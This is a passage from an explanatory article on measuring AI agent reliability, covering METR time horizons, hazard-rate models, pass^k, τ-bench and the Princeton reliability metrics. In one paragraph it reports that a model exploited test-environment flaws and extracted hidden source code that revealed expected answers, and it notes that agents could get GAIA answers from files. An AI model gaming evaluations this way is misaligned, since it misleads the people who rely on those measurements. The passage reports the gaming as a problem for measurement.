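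A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human testers are also new to each project, so someone who knows the code might need much less than two hours. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once.

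METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, which removes most chances for context errors. The horizons therefore mainly reflect execution errors and missing skills. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences from real work that METR lists, including that few of its tasks are "punishing", so an agent usually has a chance to recover from a mistake.

### Current horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The first four rows of this table come from that release and predate a correction METR made in March. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

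| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals are so wide for the strongest models because METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if it has enough tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The choice of tasks affects shorter horizons too. The January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and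 lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. In METR's original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, but between these two models the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon about fourfold. The change of tasks and the wide confidence intervals may explain part of the difference.

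Cheating can also distort the estimates. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment, or used forbidden methods, more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR found that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how such runs were detected and scored.

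METR updated its evaluations on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures presumably refer to 50% success, so they don't mean that such a model can reliably complete a week's work.

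The update also includes more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require more judgement than most of the older ones, but a model can produce a poor design because it lacks skill as well as because it overlooks a relevant circumstance.

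### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that a simple explanation for METR's results is that an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. The formula *p^n* then applies with *n* counting minutes instead of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, the task length over which the agent's chance of success halves.

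Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. As with steps, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

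METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Ord calculated that at this rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years, provided both horizons kept growing at the same rate.

Ord's model gives the same result for a 60-minute task whether it consists of six ten-minute parts or many parts of different lengths. He took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

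Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People might be better at repairing mistakes, but Ord pointed out that the pattern could also arise from combining people of different ability, or tasks that differ in difficulty per minute.

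### Falling hazard rates

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard rate by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. With the 50% horizon again written as *T*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

0.5^((*t* / *T*)^*k*).

The shape parameter *k* describes how the hazard rate changes as a task goes on. If *k* is 1, the rate stays constant and the formula matches Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises, as with a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so the risk of failure is highest early on. With *k* at 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

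Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model. The estimates were about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The next table shows the formula's results for three values of *k* with the same 50% horizon.

| Shape parameter *k* | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
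|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% | 1/7 |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% | 1/21 |

A lower *k* therefore raises success rates on very long tasks but lowers them on short ones, so it doesn't make an agent better overall. Newer models have improved mainly because their hazard rate is lower at every task length. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its *k*.

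In February 2026, Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably declines, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He remained puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. That suggests a low *k*, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models.

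Success rates on real research work also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5% for the longer tasks. Both pairs correspond to a *k* between 0.4 and 0.5. Success also depended on the kind of work, from 25% for writing code to run models efficiently to 79% for monitoring training runs, so these groups mix easy and hard tasks too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that 80% horizons on real work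 are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

### The uncertain 99% horizon

The Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic curve fit METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the log-logistic curve for seven others, while the log-logistic curve fit slightly better when all the models were analysed together. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the data are.

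The Weibull and log-logistic curves diverge at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only 1/20 as long. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon and a *k* of 0.6, the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon of about six seconds. A horizon 20 times as long would be about two minutes, close to the 104 seconds that a constant hazard rate gives. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

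More data on long tasks would help compare the curves at the other end, but measuring the 99% horizon requires many very short tasks. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing that horizon. Such tasks are hard to design and time, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If an agent fails one task in 100 and two tasks in 100 have wrong answer keys, its apparent failure rate will triple. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

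### Declines in three kinds of work

*Beyond pass@1*, a reliability study by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, compares how success declines as tasks get longer in software engineering, web research and document processing. Its 396 tasks include 33 of each kind in each of four length groups. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the basic software, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% at 5 to 30 minutes, 51% at 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

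The table gives the average share of each task that agents completed, with each part weighted by its importance. These averages combine very different patterns.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

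Software scores fell by half while document scores hardly changed, probably because the number of actions grows faster with task length for software. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task which takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a short program can convert a thousand rows as easily as ten. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The results fit the idea that errors accumulate with the number of actions, and the time a person takes is a poor guide to that number.

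The second kind of agent software let the model save notes and added them to every later prompt. This software did not improve any model's average score on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The researchers count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but a drop of 0.03 counts as harm for two models and as no effect for another.

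Each run had a limited number of steps and a budget of 120,000 input tokens. Saving notes used steps and rereading them used tokens, so an agent that kept notes could run out sooner. The result is good evidence against adding this kind of notebook to an agent with tight limits, but it doesn't show that memory is useless. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the record made agents do worse.

### Is the decline faster than geometric?

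Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster than the formula *p^n* predicts. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. They treat a task in the third group as about four short ones, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. The model completed only 22% of the tasks in that group.

But short tasks take at most five minutes and tasks in the third group take at least 30, so the third group's tasks are at least six times as long. At exactly six times, the formula predicts a 19% success rate, slightly below the actual result. For a more typical pair, such as five minutes and one hour, the ratio is 12 and the prediction is under 4%. When length is measured in human time, success in this example therefore declines more slowly than geometrically.

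The example is also unusual. Even with the researchers' factor of four, eight of the ten models did better in the third group than the formula predicts. The average success rate also rose slightly from the third group to the fourth, which a constant error rate could not produce if tasks differ only in length.

Their second example, Mistral Nemo, succeeded on 54% of short tasks and 12% of tasks in the second group. They predict 29% for the second group by treating each task as two short ones. A constant error rate would explain the drop if the longer tasks were 3.4 times as long as the short ones, which is easily possible for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes. Comparing task lengths by number of tool calls, which the researchers recorded for each task, would be a better test.

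They also report that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air did not complete even the first part of the task rose from 1% in the shortest group to 25% in the longest. They read this as a sign that agents persist in their mistakes. It could also mean that the first part of a long task is harder than the first part of a short one. For example, the step "Identify the root cause" takes more work in a large program, even for an agent that has made no earlier mistake.

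Another measure is meant to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently. DeepSeek V3's meltdown rate rose from 4% in the shortest group of tasks to 19% in the longest. However, the measure depends only on how varied the agent's tool calls are. Under the study's threshold, five calls in a row can count as a meltdown if they use at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, runs a test and writes a correction could meet that condition while working normally, which may be why two of the best models had the highest rates.

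The researchers recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to its short-task rate of 93%. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does, so with four independent parts at 93% each, the overall rate would be about 75%, lower than the original 80%. Splitting helps if it lets the system check and repeat each part, as MAKER did with the Towers of Hanoi, or if starting fresh on each part lowers the error rate.

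### Rising error rates and falling hazard

Hamilton's result seems to contradict the running-sum experiments, in which models made more errors as a run went on. But METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when the agent went wrong, so Hamilton's hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks. A *k* of 0.6 means that agents complete more eight-hour tasks than their record on one-hour tasks would predict, but it doesn't show that an agent makes fewer errors as a run goes on.

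Mixed difficulty can produce this pattern on its own, as in the earlier example of a test suite with easy and hard tasks. METR's results show such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task had only six runs, and an agent with a 90% chance of success will succeed in all six about half the time. But if every task had carried the same 50% chance, only about 3% of tasks would have had all successes or all failures.

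The hazard rate per human hour can also fall because longer tasks take the agent fewer steps per hour. Suppose a one-hour task takes an agent 20 steps and a 16-hour task takes it 80, and that in every run its error rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step. If any error is fatal, the agent completes 89% of the one-hour tasks and 49% of the 16-hour ones. An analyst who assumed a constant hazard rate per human hour would expect only 15% at 16 hours, and would conclude that the hazard rate falls, even though the error rate per step rises throughout each run.

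If the error rate per step is constant and the number of steps grows in proportion to *t*^0.6, *p^n* is exactly a Weibull curve with Hamilton's parameter *k* equal to 0.6. Doubling the human time would then add only about 50% more steps. Nobody has shown that METR's tasks follow this rule, but the document tasks in *Beyond pass@1* depart even further from a fixed number of steps per hour.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides more direct evidence that human time is an uneven measure. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI systems instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose nearly steadily elsewhere. Improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from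 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If agents find a half-hour task hardly harder than a two-minute one, the extra 28 minutes seem to add almost no risk, which lowers an estimate of *k*.

Time horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. An agent's risk of failure per minute of human work therefore depends on the kind of work.

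The hazard rate could also fall during a run. The first hour of a programming task often goes into understanding the code, and an agent that understands it well may make fewer mistakes later. Hamilton favours this kind of explanation, and suggests that the lower *k* for people reflects better error correction. That is plausible, but the human *k* should also be lower because it combines people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

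### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need to record the step at which each run went wrong to compare hazard rates task by task over repeated runs. If mixed difficulty explains Hamilton's result, the rate will be steady or rising within most tasks, even though it falls when the tasks are pooled. If the fall comes from measuring task length in human time rather than steps, it should shrink or disappear when researchers plot success against the number of steps. If agents actually become less likely to go wrong as they work, the rate should fall within individual tasks.

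Repeated runs would still leave one ambiguity, because the hardest part of a task may come at the beginning. To check this, researchers could give one agent a correct, half-finished task and compare it with an agent that reached the same point by itself. If the second agent makes fewer errors from there on, working through the first half probably helped it. If it makes more, something in its longer record may be causing the extra errors.

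Researchers could also build tasks of different lengths from parts of equal difficulty, such as programs with 5, 10 or 20 similar faults, where each repair exposes the next fault. This would be closer to a controlled experiment while keeping the work realistic, and it would show whether success falls geometrically with the number of parts.

Someone would have to decide which error ended each run. This is simple when the agent writes a wrong value into a file and never corrects it, but harder when the agent chooses a reasonable-looking database in the first hour and discovers in the tenth hour that the database cannot handle the required number of users.

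## What repeated runs of the same task show

Repeating a task requires only a way to tell whether each run succeeded, whereas finding the step where a run went wrong takes judgement. When a whole set of tasks is repeated, the pattern of failures is a clue to their cause, because random slips usually affect different tasks each time, while misunderstandings tend to affect the same ones.

### All runs or at least one

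*pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks in a test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For a task that an agent has an 80% chance of completing, pass^3 is 51% and pass@3 is 99%. Pass@k is the better guide for a programmer who can test every attempt and needs only one that works, while pass^k is more relevant to a customer whose refund depends on a single conversation.

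Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but that method slightly overestimates pass^3 on average.

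### A shop, an airline and a simulated customer

τ-bench tests agents on customer-service work for an invented online shop (115 tasks) and an invented airline (50 tasks). A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to a different city. The policy forbids changes to a basic economy ticket but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

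At the end of the run, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any figures they needed. The program checks only these results, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

Yao and colleagues also tried to remove ambiguity from the customers' instructions. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task that rarely or never succeeded. The customer wants the same thing in every run of a task, though the wording still varies.

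### What GPT-4o's scores imply

In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success and the runs were independent, pass^8 would be 0.612^8, or about 2%. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and GPT-4o must have completed some of them almost every time.

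These two scores don't show how many tasks the agent always fails and how many it fails only sometimes, because both of the invented mixes in this table fit the scores.

| Mix of tasks | Single run | All eight runs | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% always succeed, 72% succeed half the time, 3% never succeed | 61% | 25% | 97% |
| 16% always succeed, 56% succeed 80% of the time, 28% never succeed | 61% | 25% | 72% |

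Retrying could solve nearly everything in the first mix but would leave more than a quarter of the second unsolved, so researchers need pass@k as well as pass^k to judge how much retries could help.

A spread in difficulty also doesn't show whether hard tasks involve missing context or just more steps. Yao and colleagues found that shop tasks were harder when they required more changes to the database. If an agent made each change correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed in all eight runs on 43% of tasks with one change but only 3% of tasks with four, even though every failure was a random slip.

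The researchers also read the records of 40 failed GPT-4o runs. They traced four to faulty customer instructions, which they then fixed. In about 55% of the other 36, the agent gave a tool a wrong value, or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made a wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. In one run, the agent exchanged a single item for a customer who wanted to exchange several, although the policy allows only one exchange per order and tells the agent to list all the items first. The agent had the rule and failed to apply it, so this was a context error that more information would not have prevented. Yao and colleagues read only one run per task, however, so their analysis doesn't show which failures would recur.

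Removing the policy tested the value of information more directly. Without the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, and from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline, where baggage allowances, for example, depend on both membership tier and cabin class.

An agent can also fail a task in every run because the test is wrong, even if it handles the task properly. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous requests.

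### Later versions

GPT-4o's scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to Barres, τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. τ³-bench adds spoken conversations and tasks that require retrieving knowledge, and it corrects faulty tasks.

Current scores are hard to compare. In April 2026, Steel.dev listed Step-3.5-Flash first on τ-bench with 88.2%, GLM-5 with 63.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 62.9%, but its list mixes versions of the test. In June, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed self-reported τ³-bench scores for only four models, the highest being 72.9% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The GLM-5 and Claude figures are for single runs, so they don't show whether these models succeed on the same tasks each time.

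### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
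| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research questions from GAIA and the 26 tasks from the airline section of τ-bench that passed the audit. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

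For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2*r* − 1)², where *r* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1, or perfectly consistent, if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 71.5%, and both score 0.70. Two runs of the same task would both succeed about a quarter of the time for the first agent and about 60% of the time for the second.

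Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning affected some models much more than others. The score for rewording is the accuracy with reworded instructions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on the airline tasks, while the lowest score listed in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* is 0.70, which means the agent succeeded 30% less often after rewording. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools limit the harm a misreading can do, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search. Missing information doesn't explain these failures, since the reworded request contains the same facts.

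To test whether agents could predict their own failures, the researchers asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and succeeds 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed. The discrimination score measures how well ratings do this, as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Recent models are better calibrated, but their discrimination on GAIA has not noticeably improved, and in some it has worsened.

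*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which applied the same framework to a test called CORE-Bench, offers a possible reason why agents predict their own success poorly. Agents in that test were less confident when their tools returned more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to success. Context errors often produce no error message, so they give the agent no reason to lower its confidence.

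### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The airline results look more encouraging when steady successes and steady failures are counted separately. The accuracy and consistency scores in the next table come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit only three runs per task. For example, 26 tasks with three runs each make 78 runs, and 62 successes give 79.5%. A consistency of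 0.829 is exactly the score if five of the 26 tasks had both successes and failures. The last three columns follow from this arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

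Consistency barely rose because the number of mixed tasks, those a model solved in some runs but not others, barely fell. But of the tasks each model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 solved almost four in five every time, compared with at most three in ten for Claude 3 Haiku. That is a large improvement for someone who needs a task done properly every time. The Princeton score instead measures how well a user can foresee the outcome of a run, so a model that always fails does well on it.

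These counts are small, and a drop from seven mixed tasks to five could easily be chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating variation between runs from differences between tasks, and reporting how uncertain the estimates are. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three runs, so the agent can probably still fail some tasks in the "always solved" column.

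*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also suggests that stronger models can be much more consistent. It ran two models three times each on a different kind of task, finding the root cause of a fault. The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once, but it solved just 7–8% of cases in some runs and not others, compared with 32–36% for the weaker model. With the weaker model, the same agent software scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs, so a comparison based on one run could easily have favored the wrong system.

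The Princeton team has also corrected its own work. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the first outcome consistency formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, even one that succeeded in four runs out of five. The 30% to 75% range in the team's earlier article, *New Paper* by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, predates the correction. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in their working directory or from copies online, and it blocked both. After making these changes and adding newer models, the team still finds that reliability lags.

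In the earlier article, Rabanser and colleagues say they might be wrong because their choice of metrics is partly subjective and because unpredictable failures might stop mattering if they became rare enough. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they don't believe a straight-line projection of the trend, which reaches perfect reliability within three years.

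### Retries or better information

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in only some runs on roughly 42% of tasks, where another attempt could help. It failed every run on the remaining 22%, so retrying did not help there.

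The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the grading program checked. Separately, they let agents retry up to five times after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table shows pass^3 for each version.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
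|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped about as much as several retries. Kimi gained much more from retries, which suggests that more of its failures were random. Retries with feedback worked best for all three, but these results overstate how much any of the remedies would help in practice. The agents learned from the grading program when they had failed, and both the feedback and the clearer instructions drew on what it checked. Someone booking a real flight has no such program, so a failure may go unnoticed and never be retried.

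A vague instruction can also produce mixed results that look like random slips. An agent may interpret the instruction differently from one run to the next, and only one reading may satisfy the grader. The agent may eventually choose the right reading if the task is retried, but a clearer instruction removes the problem.

Another remedy is to make an agent behave the same way every time, but the results are mixed. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents succeeded 90.2% of the time when they used similar tools in a similar order across runs, and 61.2% of the time when they didn't. This difference may arise because easy tasks produce both steadier behaviour and more successes. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models and made them reuse a fixed plan, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for one, rose slightly for another,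 and hardly changed for the third. If a fixed plan leaves out something important, the agent repeats the omission in every run.

Repeated runs can help in choosing a remedy. If an agent fails in only some runs, retrying makes sense when a check can recognise success, and voting makes sense when the right answer is the most common one. If it fails in every run, it makes more sense to add the information that seems to be missing and run the task again. If the agent then succeeds, the missing information was probably the cause. If it still fails, it may lack a skill or be ignoring what it was given, or the test may be faulty.

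## Tests in which needed information is missing

Researchers can take a task that a model can do and remove information it needs, instead of supplying a fact that seems to be missing. Unless it guesses correctly, the model must then notice what is missing, ask for it, and use the answer. A final score alone doesn't show which of these steps failed, so the more informative tests also record the model's questions.

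### The same instruction in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same instructions both all at once and in pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the model first gets only the question of how long Jay needs, then the other facts one message at a time. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers from the other facts alone will say three hours, and must later correct this to five.

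The experiment covered 600 instructions of six kinds: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could guess wrong several times without penalty.

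Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction piece by piece than when they received it whole. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. When models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they scored 95% as high as with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Scores for the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

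The models could still often do the tasks, but much less consistently. Laban and colleagues compared the best and worst tenths of each model's runs on the same instruction. The best-case score fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Missing information can therefore cause failures that look random.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to early guesses. Models proposed full solutions before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and relied on those solutions when new facts arrived. In a follow-up on four of the six tasks, the simulated user ended by repeating every piece of information in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when given the bulleted list without the earlier conversation. The facts were the same, so the earlier conversation, including the model's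 own wrong answers, probably accounts for most of the difference. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the first error came from a missing fact instead of a slip.

The experiment mainly tests whether models use the information they are given, because the user supplies every fact without being asked. Real users may never mention the melting, which is why Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably underestimates the problem. But few people reveal their requirements one sentence at a time, so the researchers also tried splitting them into fewer pieces with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became unreliable even with two pieces.

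In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which added document search to this kind of test, models asked for clarification in 41% of their replies and tried to answer in 44%.

### Removing facts from an agent's task

Agents that work alone for a long time may have to ask for missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how interacting with a user can help agents with underspecified software tasks. In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues extended such tests to longer tasks of several kinds. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each request, producing 285 incomplete versions. The agent could question a simulated user, who knew the deleted facts and told it to use its best judgement about anything else.

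The table shows results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas, a test in which agents choose among many software tools. Each score is the share of tasks the model completed in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Complete request | Facts missing, no questions allowed | Facts missing, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
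| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The models scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. A model that solves a task half the time passes that filter seven times in eight, so some of the drop could have occurred even if no information had been removed. But asking helped all of these models, and chance in the selection can't explain that improvement.

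GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three benchmarks and usually gained the least per question. A second model reviewed the runs and judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked any. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the software tasks.

The threshold for asking also depends on the instructions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. The extra questions raised the gain in completed parts of tasks from 17 to 26 percentage points. Whether they would be worth an executive's time depends on the stakes, as in the earlier rule for when to ask. The researchers measured the gain from questions but not the burden on the user.

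### Noticing, asking and using the answer

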